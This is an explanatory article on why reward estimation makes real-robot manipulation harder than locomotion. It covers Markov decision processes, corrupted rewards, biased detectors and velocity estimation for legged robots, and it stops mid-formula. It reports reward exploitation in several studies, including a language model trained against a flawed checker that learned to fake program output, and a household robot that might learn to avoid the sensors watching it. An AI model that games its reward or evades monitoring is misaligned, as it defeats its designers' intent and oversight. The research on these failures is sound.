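# Reward estimation in real-world reinforcement learning: why robot locomotion succeeded before manipulation

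## Reinforcement learning, rewards and robots: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward. The program tries an action, receives a number that grades the outcome, and shifts towards behaviour that has earned higher numbers, without being shown the correct action. The method became famous through board games and video games, where a program can practise for as long as the computers run and the rules of the game supply the score. It is harder to apply to robots, because hardware wears out and nobody can speed up a trial in the physical world. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) also point out in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robot, unlike an agent in a video game, does not come with a score to learn from. Somebody has to define the score and find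 a way for the robot to obtain it from its sensors.

### The loop and the quantity it maximises

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives an observation at each time step, chooses an action, and then receives a reward and the next observation. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) illustrates this with a robot arm that has to return a table tennis ball over the net. The observation is the position and velocity of the ball and of the arm's joints. The action is a set of motor torques, and the reward could depend on whether the hit succeeded, minus a penalty for the energy used. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work it is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters so that it collects more reward.

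The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action) and a reward function, which assigns a number to what the robot has done or brought about. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state or the reward.

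A policy should maximise reward over time rather than reward at the next step. The usual measure is the expected discounted return,

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with 0 ≤ γ < 1,

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average over many runs, since the same policy rarely produces the same run twice.

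Suppose a legged robot's reward at each step is the number of centimetres it has moved forward, and each run lasts three steps. One policy shuffles ahead and earns 1, 1 and 1. Another crouches for two steps and then jumps, earning 0, 0 and 4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the shuffle is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the jump 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, so learning should favour the jump. With γ = 0.5, the shuffle is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and the jump 0.25 × 4 = 1, so learning should favour the shuffle. Researchers have to tune γ by hand, and Kober and colleagues note that in robotics too low a value can make even the optimal controller unstable. When a task has a natural end, as one attempt at a grasp does, researchers often add up the rewards of the attempt, or "episode", without discounting.

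The return also has to vary between policies. If everything the robot tries earns the same total reward, the return provides no way to distinguish better behaviour from worse, and learning stalls. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the future return from a given state, so they can evaluate an action before the episode ends.

### What the designer wants and what the learner receives

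People use the word "reward" for three different things. The first is what the designer wants, such as a tidy kitchen. The second is the reward function, a rule the designer writes to represent that goal, such as one point for every plate in the rack. The third is the number the learner receives, which on a physical robot depends on a camera or other sensor detecting the plates. When the robot must infer the true reward from sensors, this number is a reward estimate.

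A reward rule can fail to capture what its designer wants even when the reward is measured perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race because points were a poor proxy for winning. The paper also describes a hypothetical house robot that steps into the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so the measured reward is wrong even if the rule is faultless.

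Everitt and colleagues describe both failures with one formula, R_obs(s) = C_s(R_true(s)), where R_obs(s) is the observed reward in state s, R_true(s) is the true reward, and C_s is a "corruption function" that can differ from state to state. In most states C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1, the highest value on their scale. The formula also covers the boat race because they define the true reward as the one that matches the designer's intent. For robots it helps to treat the two failures separately, because a better reward rule would fix the boat race but not the shower.

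Random noise in a reward estimate is a smaller problem than bias. Suppose a robot has to fill a bin with bolts, and a scale under the bin supplies the reward. If the scale reads a few grams high or low at random, the errors cancel over many attempts, and the policy that fills the bin fastest still earns the most reward. But if the scale also reads high whenever the gripper leans on the rim, leaning earns reward too, and the algorithm will tend to learn it. Collecting more data with the same scale does not remove this bias. Behaviour that scores well on the given reward without achieving the intended result is called reward exploitation.

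Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner, however clever, can work out from the rewards alone which readings to distrust. For every world in which baking cakes is truly good and the shower reading is false, there is another in which the shower is truly good and the cake reading is false, and the robot receives identical rewards in both. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. This is a limiting case, since an engineer usually knows a good deal about which sensors to trust and where. That outside knowledge, rather than the learning algorithm, makes a reward estimate usable.

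### States, sensors and the vocabulary of robot learning

The true state is the full set of physical facts that bear on a task, such as positions, velocities and contacts. A simulator has this state in memory, but a robot must estimate it from observations. In the table tennis case, a filter (a program that combines successive noisy readings) estimates where the ball is and how uncertain that estimate is. Very different states can also look alike to the sensors. For example, a gripper's finger positions are almost the same whether it has closed on a thin card or on nothing. This kind of problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process.

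Locomotion means moving the robot's own body through the world, as in walking. Manipulation means changing the state of other objects through contact, as when an arm pushes a peg into a hole. Proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles, motor currents and body rotation, can be enough for walking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey of results on physical machines, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) report that the first deep-learned walking controllers for four-legged robots were "blind", meaning they used only proprioception, and that they walked on flat indoor floors.

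A robot receives a dense reward at every step. For a walking robot, Tang and colleagues give the example of a reward based on the error between the robot's forward speed and its commanded speed. A sparse reward comes only on success or at the end of an attempt. A grasping robot, for example, might receive 1 if the object has left the table and 0 otherwise. Designers often make a sparse reward denser by adding hints, such as the remaining distance to a target. This practice, called reward shaping, speeds up learning but adds another term that can diverge from what the designer wanted.

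A reset returns the robot and objects to a starting state between attempts. When a robot learning to balance a pole drops it, a person typically has to put it back. Some researchers build the reset into the experiment. Ibarz and colleagues describe a two-armed robot that learned to fit a block into a shape-sorting cube held in its own left arm. The arm could move the cube to a new position for the next round of practice without human help. Holding the cube also gave the learning algorithm the cube's position, a part of the true state that it would otherwise have had to extract from camera images. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that this works in a laboratory but is hard to arrange in open surroundings.

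Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. In 2013, Kober and colleagues found relatively few policies that performed well when transferred directly, among them controllers for maze navigation, very basic robot soccer and multi-legged walking. In 2024, Tang and colleagues reported that the most mature four-legged walking controllers were trained this way, mostly with no further training on the robot ("zero-shot" transfer).

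Imitation learning needs no reward function because the policy copies demonstrations. For example, a person can move a robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot records its joint angles, velocities and accelerations. The resulting policy is often good but not good enough, so researchers then use reinforcement learning to improve it.

### Goal specification as an old problem

Well before deep networks dominated the field, roboticists knew that reward functions were hard to write. Kober and colleagues grouped the difficulties of robot reinforcement learning under four "curses": the number of dimensions, the difficulty of collecting real-world samples, the inaccuracy of models, and the specification of goals. They observed that a reward function is often far simpler to state than the behaviour itself, but that a good one can be surprisingly hard to define. A table tennis robot that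 earns reward only for winning a match may never earn any. If the reward favours hitting the ball very hard, the robot may score well but wreck its arm. In a related task, where the robot has to keep a ball bouncing on a racket, a reward for bringing the ball near a desired height can lead the robot to simply raise the racket with the ball resting on it.

Their worked example is ball-in-a-cup, a children's toy in which a ball hangs from a cup on a string, here 40 cm long. The player must swing the ball up and catch it in the cup. The obvious reward, 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, scores a near miss the same as any other miss. In the original experiments, Kober and Peters therefore first based the reward on the smallest distance between ball and cup during the attempt. The robot learned to hit the cup with the ball from below or the side, which is much easier than a catch and scored comparatively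 well.

Their repair was to grade a single moment, t_c, when the ball passes the rim of the cup on its way down:

r(t_c) = exp(−α(x_c − x_b)² − α(y_c − y_b)²), with α = 100,

and to give zero at every other moment. Here (x_c, y_c) is the horizontal position of the cup and (x_b, y_b) that of the ball. A ball that comes down through the centre earns 1. If the distances are in metres, a ball that comes down 5 cm off centre earns about 0.78, and one that is 20 cm off earns about 0.02. A knock from below earns nothing.

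Under the new rule, a ball that never rises above the rim also earns nothing, however near it came, so a robot starting from scratch could have practised for a long time without receiving any reward. The researchers avoided this problem by starting with imitation. A person guided the arm through the motion, and when the robot copied it, the ball rose above the rim but missed the cup by several centimetres. The robot then improved through reinforcement learning, and after about 75 iterations the ball regularly went in. The formula requires the position of the ball at one particular instant, which the robot's joint sensors cannot measure because the ball is not part of its body.

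### Why walking first?

According to Tang and colleagues, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported by 2024 that they used reinforcement learning in the controllers of their four-legged robots, for work such as industrial inspection. The same survey describes learned manipulation as less mature, with few real-world deployments. Later articles suggest that this gap has persisted. In *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping*, Liao (2026) reports an MIT professor's view that the central challenge now lies in touch, force and real-world control, more than in bigger models or faster computing. In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, a newspaper column from November 2026, Black likewise writes that the future of humanoid robots depends on lower costs and greater dexterity.

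Learned walking reached commercial products while learned object handling lagged behind. One possible explanation is that "move forward at this speed" is easy to write as a reward and fairly easy to measure, whereas a folded shirt is awkward to define and even harder to detect. But difficulty of measurement may not explain the gap, because most walking robots learned in simulation, where a program can read the position of a shirt as exactly as the speed of a leg.

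## Why a simulator gives the reward for free and the physical world does not

A reward function R(s) takes the true state s as its input. A simulator already computes s at every step to work out what happens next, so calculating the reward takes a few more lines of arithmetic. A physical robot can use exactly the same function, but the true state is not available.

### One task, two ways to compute the reward

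Suppose the task is to leave a cup upright on a shelf. In a simulator, a designer could write the whole reward like this:

```
tilt     = angle_between(cup.axis, vertical)       # degrees
gap      = cup.base_height - shelf.top_height      # metres
standing = tilt < 10 and abs(gap) < 0.005
released = not touching(gripper, cup)
reward   = 1 if standing and released and above(cup, shelf) else 0
```

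The program calculates all these quantities from numbers it already stores, so it can calculate the tilt even when the gripper would hide the cup from a camera. The designer may have chosen a poor rule (allowing 10 degrees of tilt is generous for a full cup), but the program applies that rule without error.

A robot has to estimate the cup's tilt before it can apply the same rule. A camera takes a picture, a detector finds the cup in it, and a second program estimates the cup's position and tilt, which the robot compares with 10 degrees. Each step can introduce errors. The gripper may block the camera's view, or the shelf may show through a glass cup. The detector may pick out a jar of the same colour. The pose estimate may be a few degrees out because one image gives little information about depth, or because the camera is slightly crooked. Even a small error in the tilt can make the reward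 completely wrong, since 9.9 degrees earns 1 and 10.1 degrees earns 0.

Suppose the cup leans at 12 degrees, so the true reward is 0, and the pose estimates have a standard deviation of 3 degrees around the true angle. About one estimate in four will fall below 10 degrees and produce a reward of 1. If the crooked camera also makes every cup look 3 degrees straighter than it is, that share rises to about 63%.

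Reward error rates on real robots vary widely. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), a robot searched furniture for an object and received its reward from an object detector. Every episode began with the object out of view, so a high reward early in the episode was almost certainly a mistake. By that test, the detector mislabelled 2.7% of episodes in one bookshelf task, 23.8% in a task with a shelf and a cabinet, and 68.8% in another bookshelf task. The robot still learned to search well in the last task, with a search score of 81% compared with 92% in the first. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that the harm from wrong labels does not depend only on how common they are.

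The simulator's reward is free only once somebody has built the simulator. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* that a simulation never matches the world exactly and that building a new one for every task and environment can become prohibitively expensive.

### Random noise and systematic error

The robot's reward estimate can be written as

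r̂ = R(s) + ε + b(s),

where R(s) is the true reward, ε is random noise that averages zero in every state, and b(s) is the systematic error, the average amount by which the estimate is wrong in state s. As with the scale under the bolt bin, ε cancels over many runs and b(s) does not, so a learner that maximises the estimated return is maximising the true return plus whatever b(s) it can collect along the way.

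Averaging out noise still takes time. Suppose two ways of placing the cup have true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the noise on each attempt has a standard deviation of 0.5. After ten attempts with each, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.22, more than twice the real gap. After 1,000 attempts with each, it is about 0.02, small enough to tell which method is better. A simulator can run those 2,000 attempts quickly, but a robot that needs half a minute for each would take almost 17 hours.

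Systematic error causes a different problem. Suppose the detector wrongly classifies a cup lying on its side, with its mouth towards the camera, as upright and scores it 0.9, when the true reward is 0. Trying to place the cup upright gives an average reward of 0.6, because the robot sometimes drops it. A robot that maximises the estimated reward will learn to lay the cup on its side, facing the camera.

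Differences in b(s) between states cause the damage. If the detector added 0.1 to every reward, the ranking of behaviours would stay the same, at least when all attempts last equally long. If an attempt can end early, a constant bonus at every step favours making it last longer. Noise can also turn into systematic error. The scatter in the tilt estimates above was unbiased, but after the threshold is applied, a cup at 12 degrees earns 0.25 on average instead of 0. That error is fairly mild because a straighter cup still earns more, about 0.75 on average at 8 degrees. The error for the cup lying on its side is worse because that cup earns more than one that is actually upright.

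In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a robot arm to reach a target position and corrupted its success signal to test whether false positives or false negatives harm learning more. The arm still learned the task when they randomly marked a very large share of successes as failures, but its performance fell sharply as they marked more failures as successes. Their explanation is that a false positive encourages the robot to return to a state that does not solve the task, whereas after a false negative it can still learn from the successes that do register. However, the errors were random, so they favoured no particular wrong position, and the number of false rewards may explain much of the result. If the arm is on target in one step out of a hundred, a 10% false-positive rate produces about ten false rewards for every true one, while a 10%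 false-negative rate removes one true reward in ten.

The most detailed experiments on this question come from language models, where an automatic checker passes or fails each answer and researchers can control its errors exactly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the checker by

J = (share of right answers it passes) − (share of wrong answers it passes).

On average, a right answer earns J more than a wrong one. In their model of training, the proportion p of wrong answers changes at the rate

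dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is a learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. A checker that passes 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.3. Learning is slower than with a perfect checker but ends in the same place. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the formula predicts.

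An engineer who knows the error rates can remove the bias they cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) replaces each observed reward with a corrected one whose average equals the true reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, the correction subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by J. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a pass counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail as (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. Failures then average 0 and successes average 1. This works only if the detector is equally unreliable about all failures, so it would not help with the lying cup, which the detector gets wrong nearly every time.

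Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this second kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two language models on sums with decimals and building specific faults into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, training stalled at a mediocre level, because by about step 50 nearly every answer passed and there was almost nothing left to learn from. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write a program with made-up output, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero.

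Egashira and colleagues also found that such a collapse can happen even when the checker initially makes very few false positives. Training makes the behaviour that triggers these errors more common, so the initial error rate is a poor guide to the final one. Similarly, a robot's detector that correctly classifies 99% of a fixed set of test images may still be useless as a reward if the policy can learn to produce images like the other 1%. *CriticHack* (2026) found that robot policies trained on a learned visual reward had about 9 percentage points more wrong-object failures than those trained on the true reward.

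*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such studies, also finds that false positives the learner can exploit generally make performance plateau or collapse, while random errors mostly cause delay. It adds that random errors also lower final performance when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Every physical robot has a fixed training budget, so a delay can mean that training ends before the robot has learned the task.

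### Rewards that are wrong and rewards that never arrive

A robot that allows for false reward readings can still perform badly. Using the model of corrupted rewards from the previous section, Everitt and colleagues compared an ideal learner that maximises the observed reward with one that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. They made the problem easier by assuming that the designer guarantees at most two states give false readings, that the learner can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even so, they proved that in some problems of this kind both learners do almost as badly as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states whose readings the designer has not certified, so with ten such states the loss is 0.9.

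This happens because the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered "decoupled" feedback, in which the learner can also find out about a state's reward from elsewhere. If at most q vantage points are corrupted, the learner can find a state's true reward by majority vote once it has observed the state from more than 2q of them. With q = 2, five vantage points are enough, since at least three must be right. A single vantage point known to be reliable would also be enough. For the cup, a rough equivalent would be a second camera, a scale under the shelf or a person who looks through the photographs afterwards. The errors have to be independent, though. Five cameras that feed the same detector might all lead it to mistake the lying cup for an upright one.

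Everitt and colleagues assume that a reading arrives whenever the learner enters a state. Often no reading arrives, because the arm blocks the camera or the person who judges the result has gone home. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model to cover this case. The environment generates the true reward, and a second process, called the monitor, determines what the learner sees of it. The monitor has its own states (a sensor is on or off, the owner is in or out), and the learner may be able to influence them, sometimes by accepting a penalty. At each step the learner receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". It still aims to maximise the true reward, whether or not it sees that reward.

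Their example is a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. The robot receives no penalty, though the floor is just as wet. If the software records the missing reward as 0, the robot will learn to prefer unobserved spills to observed ones, and it might even learn to avoid the sensors. A missing reward (⊥) therefore differs from a sparse one. In a sparse-reward task, a 0 means that the cup is not yet on the shelf, while ⊥ carries no information about the outcome.

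Missing rewards also disrupt the usual methods of exploration. Many algorithms are "optimistic", meaning that they treat anything untried as good until a reward shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The learner sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The penalty keeps an optimistic learner from ever pressing the button. It walks to the nearer coin again and again, and since it never sees the reward, its high estimate of that coin's value never changes. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the learner has to accept the penalty for some measurements before it can discover this. *Beyond Optimism* proposes a method that deliberately visits whatever it has tried least, and proves that this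 method eventually finds the best policy.

That guarantee requires a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing, and every reward must be observable at least some of the time. If no reward ever appears, the problem is hopeless. For a robot with a camera, some rewards are usually missing and some of the others are wrong.

The natural remedy is to learn a model of the reward where it is visible and use its predictions elsewhere. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tried this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated plant-watering robot on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering, but it could see these rewards only in the left half of the room. It learned to water correctly in both halves. But when the right half contained cacti, which carried an unseen penalty of 1 for watering,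 the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. A more cautious method trained 500 reward models and gave weight to the most pessimistic predictions. With this method, the robot watered some unfamiliar plants about a fifth as often. Tests on real robots remain future work.

### Taking away the simulator's advantages one at a time

The theory leaves open how much a measured reward costs in practice, compared with the other things a simulator provides. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulation, where they could add or remove each advantage separately. A three-fingered hand had to move a three-pronged object, 15 cm across, to a set position and angle. They varied three conditions:

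- the reward was either the true one, computed from the object's exact position, or a learned one, the score of a classifier trained on examples of the finished task;
- the policy received either the exact state or camera images;
- the object either went back to a starting position between attempts or stayed where it was.

They counted how many samples (single time steps of experience) one standard learning algorithm needed before the object's average error during training fell below 0.15. An error of 0.15 corresponds to about 4 cm if the angle is perfect, or 27 degrees if the position is perfect. Each result covers three runs.

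| Policy input | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | True | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Exact state | Learned | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Images | True | 800,000 | Not reached |
| Images | Learned | Not reached | Not reached |

With the true reward, resets and the exact state, the simulated hand needed 200,000 samples. Replacing the true reward with a learned one raised this to 700,000. Removing resets alone raised it to 500,000, and replacing the exact state with images alone raised it to 800,000. Removing resets and using a learned reward together, still with the exact state, raised it to a million. The physical version of this hand acts ten times a second, so 200,000 samples would take about five and a half hours and a million would take about 28 hours.

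In the lower half of the table, learning from images with resets succeeded with the true reward but failed with the learned reward. Learning from images without resets, the situation closest to the real world, failed even with the true reward, so a perfect reward sensor would not have been enough.

These results cover one task, one algorithm and one kind of learned reward. The true reward also rose steadily as the object approached its goal, which helps learning, so some of its advantage may come from that shape rather than from its accuracy.

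The two upper entries in the right-hand column also look better than they are. When Zhu and colleagues tested policies trained without resets from a range of starting positions, the errors were very large, although the training scores had been good. During training, nothing moved the object away once it had reached the goal, so the hand spent much of the remaining time with the object already in place. This kept the average error low but taught the policy little about reaching the goal from elsewhere. Resets provide varied starting positions, and therefore information about which situations the policy will have to handle. A simulator can reset by overwriting some numbers in memory, whereas a physical robot needs a person, a machine or a second learned skill to do it.

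Zhu and colleagues chose a learned skill. Their system alternates between a policy trained to reach the goal and a second policy rewarded for moving the object into unfamiliar positions. They also trained a network to compress each camera image into a few numbers, which brings learning from images closer to learning from the exact state. Of the methods they tried in simulation with images, a learned reward and no resets, only the full system solved all three tasks.

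They then tested the system on a physical three-fingered hand with a single colour camera and no sensors on the objects. One task was to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target angle. The other was to slide four beads along a 22 cm rod, two to each end, to within 2 cm of their goal positions. A person spent less than an hour collecting 200 pictures of the finished task, then left the hand to practise alone. This version used the second policy but left out the image compression. It learned effective behaviour after 5 hours on one task and 17 on the other (the paper's captions are inconsistent about which was which) and succeeded from nearly all starting positions. A comparison system without the second policy failed from most of them. After about 20 hours on the bead task, the success rate was above 80%, compared with 10% for random movements.

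A robot can learn some manipulation tasks on real hardware from a reward it infers itself. Gupta and colleagues call their own tasks "somewhat simplistic" and note that the workspace was small. The valve and the rod also held the parts in place, so nothing could roll off the table.

### Evaluation needs the same measurement

Without sensors on the objects, Zhu and colleagues also could not tell during training how well the hand was doing. They saved copies of the policy at regular intervals and tested them all afterwards, and for the beads they set up each starting position manually. They still needed an outside measurement of success to evaluate the system, even though it learned without one.

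A learned reward can't verify the policy trained on it. If the policy has found a state that the classifier scores too highly, the average reward goes up while the true success rate goes down. Independent tests are slow on a physical robot, which limits how many researchers run. Zhu and colleagues tested each valve policy from eight starting angles. Even eight successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of only 63%. In a simulator, the few lines of code that compute the reward can also score thousands of test runs, which makes it much easier to notice that a policy has gone wrong and to compare designs.

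## Forward velocity: a reward that a walking robot can measure

A reward for walking can be calculated from little more than the speed of the robot's body over the ground. Unlike a reward for placing a cup, it requires no knowledge of other objects. The reward is also dense, so even an untrained robot that only twitches and shifts by a few millimetres gets feedback, and small improvements in its gait increase the reward.

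The rewards for single steps also add up to the result the designer wants. If each step earns the distance covered since the last one, the undiscounted total for an attempt is

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₀,

which is the distance from start to finish. Rocking to and fro earns nothing overall, because the robot loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. In the ball-in-a-cup task, by contrast, the robot could bring the ball close to the cup without getting any nearer to a catch.

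A legged robot usually carries encoders, which measure its joint angles, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. Most of the other terms of a walking reward, such as a penalty for tilting the body, can be computed from these sensors, but none of them measures speed over the ground. A car's speed can be calculated from how fast its wheels turn, but a walking robot's feet keep leaving the ground, so the forward velocity in its reward also has to be estimated.

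The designer also has to choose which velocity to reward. In early trials for *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) rewarded a four-legged robot for speed along its own forward axis, and it learned to dive onto its head. A robot pitched 60 degrees nose-down and falling straight down at 1 m/s has a speed of 0.87 m/s along that axis, although it isn't moving forward over the ground. A perfect speed sensor would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the reward rule. They fixed it by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane.

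### Measuring speed from outside the robot

Robots were learning to walk from feedback on real hardware by 1990, when Pattie Maes and Rodney Brooks had a six-legged machine learn to coordinate its legs. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004), Kohl and Stone wanted a faster trot for the Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They described each gait by 12 numbers, such as the height of a foot's path and the share of time the foot spends on the ground. To test a gait, an Aibo simply timed its walk between two fixed landmarks. Because the distance never changed, a shorter time always meant a faster gait.

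The times were noisy, so the robots tested each gait three times and averaged the results, which cuts random error by a factor of about 1.7. Three Aibos made just over 1,000 crossings in about three hours, and people only had to change the batteries. The best gait reached 291 mm/s, compared with 254 mm/s for the best hand-tuned gait and 270 mm/s for the best earlier learned one. It kept each foot on the ground only 43% of the time, although Kohl and Stone had expected the ideal to be at least half.

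This method gives one number per crossing, so it suits a robot that can already walk. When Kohl and Stone started from random gaits, the Aibos moved violently and often broke down. Their best result came from starting with a gait that a person had roughly tuned.

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network with random initial weights to control Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg. Motion capture equipment placed around the room measured the robot's position. The reward was the distance moved forward since the previous step, minus penalties for jerky movements, rolling sideways and folding the front legs under the body. After about 400 attempts of up to ten seconds each, roughly two hours in all, Minitaur walked at 0.32 m/s.

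Position tracking suits this reward well. If the tracker's error never exceeds 1 cm, the error in the total reward for an attempt never exceeds 2 cm, however long the attempt lasts. By contrast, a speed estimate that is 0.1 m/s too high adds 10 cm of false distance every second.

The motion capture data was used only to compute the reward. The policy received motor angles, body tilt and rates of rotation from sensors on the robot, so it could run without the tracking system after training. The trained robot walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs in all ten trials of these tests, though it had practised only on flat ground. But it could keep learning only where there were cameras, and a person had to reset it whenever it fell or ran out of room.

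A treadmill is another way to measure speed from outside the robot, since a robot that stays in place on a moving belt must be walking at the belt's speed. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a humanoid has to keep up with a treadmill running at 0.15 m/s while a robot arm acts as its teacher.

### Estimating speed from inside the robot

The IMU measures acceleration, and adding up acceleration over time gives velocity:

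v̂_t = v̂_{t−1} + a_t Δt,

where v̂ is the estimated velocity, a_t the measured acceleration and Δt the time between readings. Any constant error in a_t adds up as well. Accelerometers also respond to gravity, which the program has to subtract using its estimate of the body's tilt. If that estimate is wrong by one degree, about 0.17 m/s² of gravity looks like forward acceleration. After three seconds, a robot that is standing still appears to be moving at 0.5 m/s, a normal walking speed for a small robot. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, compared such an estimate with the true velocity of their four-legged robot. It was good just after calibration and drifted away within a few seconds.

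The legs provide a second estimate, called leg odometry, that does not drift in this way. A program can calculate where each foot is relative to the body from the joint angles, which the encoders measure, and the lengths of the leg segments. If a foot is planted on the ground and moves backwards relative to the body at 0.5 m/s, the body must be moving forwards at 0.5 m/s.

The calculation assumes that the foot stays still on the ground. Suppose it slips backwards at 0.1 m/s while the joints move exactly as before. The encoders still give 0.5 m/s, but the body is moving at only 0.4 m/s, so the robot receives 25% too much reward. If its feet slid back at 0.5 m/s on ice, it would receive the full reward without moving forward.

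This systematic error depends on the gait, so it can change which gait the robot learns. For example, if one gait grips the floor and travels at 0.45 m/s, and another slips and travels at 0.40 m/s but is estimated at 0.50 m/s, a learner that maximises the estimated reward will choose the slower gait.

The program must also detect which feet are on the ground, because the same rule would count a foot swinging forwards through the air as the body moving backwards. Bohlinger and colleagues' robot had no contact sensors, so their program treated all four feet as always on the ground, and its velocity estimates were consistently too low.

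Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues, in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, handled the same problem by assuming that the lowest foot is planted and does not slip. The IMU shows which way is down, the joint angles show which foot is lowest, and the body's velocity is the reverse of that foot's velocity relative to the body. The walking reward was mainly this velocity in the desired direction, with smaller terms for swinging the feet the same way and keeping the body level. A real four-legged robot learned to walk forwards at about 0.3 m/s after 130 attempts, which took 40 minutes of movement and about two hours in total, with no equipment installed in the room.

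Hafner and colleagues then tested in simulation what happens when the assumptions fail. On blocks of random height, the lowest foot is often not the one carrying the weight. Two-legged robots still learned to walk when the block heights differed by up to about 1 cm, a four-legged robot up to 4 cm, and a six-legged robot up to 20 cm. More legs also make a robot more stable, so these limits don't measure the reward error alone. Their three-legged robot could hardly move without sliding its feet. It reached only 0.01 m/s, compared with 0.62 m/s for the similar four-legged one, and this gap doesn't measure the reward error alone either.

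### Combining the two estimates

Accelerometers follow quick changes well but drift. Leg odometry does not drift, but it fails when a foot slips or the program picks the wrong foot. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses both. It first predicts the velocity from the acceleration and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the value from the legs:

v̂ = v_acc + K(v_leg − v_acc), with K between 0 and 1.

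A full Kalman filter calculates the weight K from how uncertain each source is, but a fixed K shows the effect. Suppose the one-degree tilt error adds 0.17 m/s² of false acceleration, the filter runs 20 times a second, and K is 0.1. Each step adds about 0.009 m/s of drift, and each correction removes a tenth of the accumulated error. The error therefore levels off at about 0.08 m/s, whereas without the leg measurements it would grow by 0.17 m/s every second.

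The filter reduces the error from brief slips but not from steady slipping. In the long run its estimate follows the velocity measured from the legs, so if the feet slip at 0.1 m/s throughout, the estimate ends up 0.1 m/s too high, on top of any remaining drift.

*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) used a filter of this kind on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with contact sensors in its feet. Whenever a sensor registered contact, the program treated that foot as stationary and used it to correct the IMU. Compared with motion capture, the estimates of the body's orientation and turning rate were very accurate, and the estimate of forward velocity was acceptable. The position estimate, calculated by adding up velocity, drifted over several attempts but was good enough within a single one. The robot had learned to copy recorded movements in simulation and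 was now refining them on real ground. Half of its reward came from matching joint angles, so the velocity estimate mattered less than in the other rewards.

Researchers are still working on these estimates. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) reports that walking shakes the robot's body, which makes the velocity estimate noisier. The paper uses a neural network trained on motion capture data to improve the filter's estimates. The robot needs a laboratory only to collect the training data.

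### How accurate does the speed have to be?

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine began their experiments indoors with a virtual-reality tracking system, which is hard to use outdoors, and then switched to the A1's built-in Kalman filter. The filter was much less accurate and consistently underestimated the robot's speed, but the robot still learned to walk.

The form of the reward helps to explain why. For a target speed v*, a robot moving more slowly than the target earned

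r = 1 − (v* − v)/(2v*),

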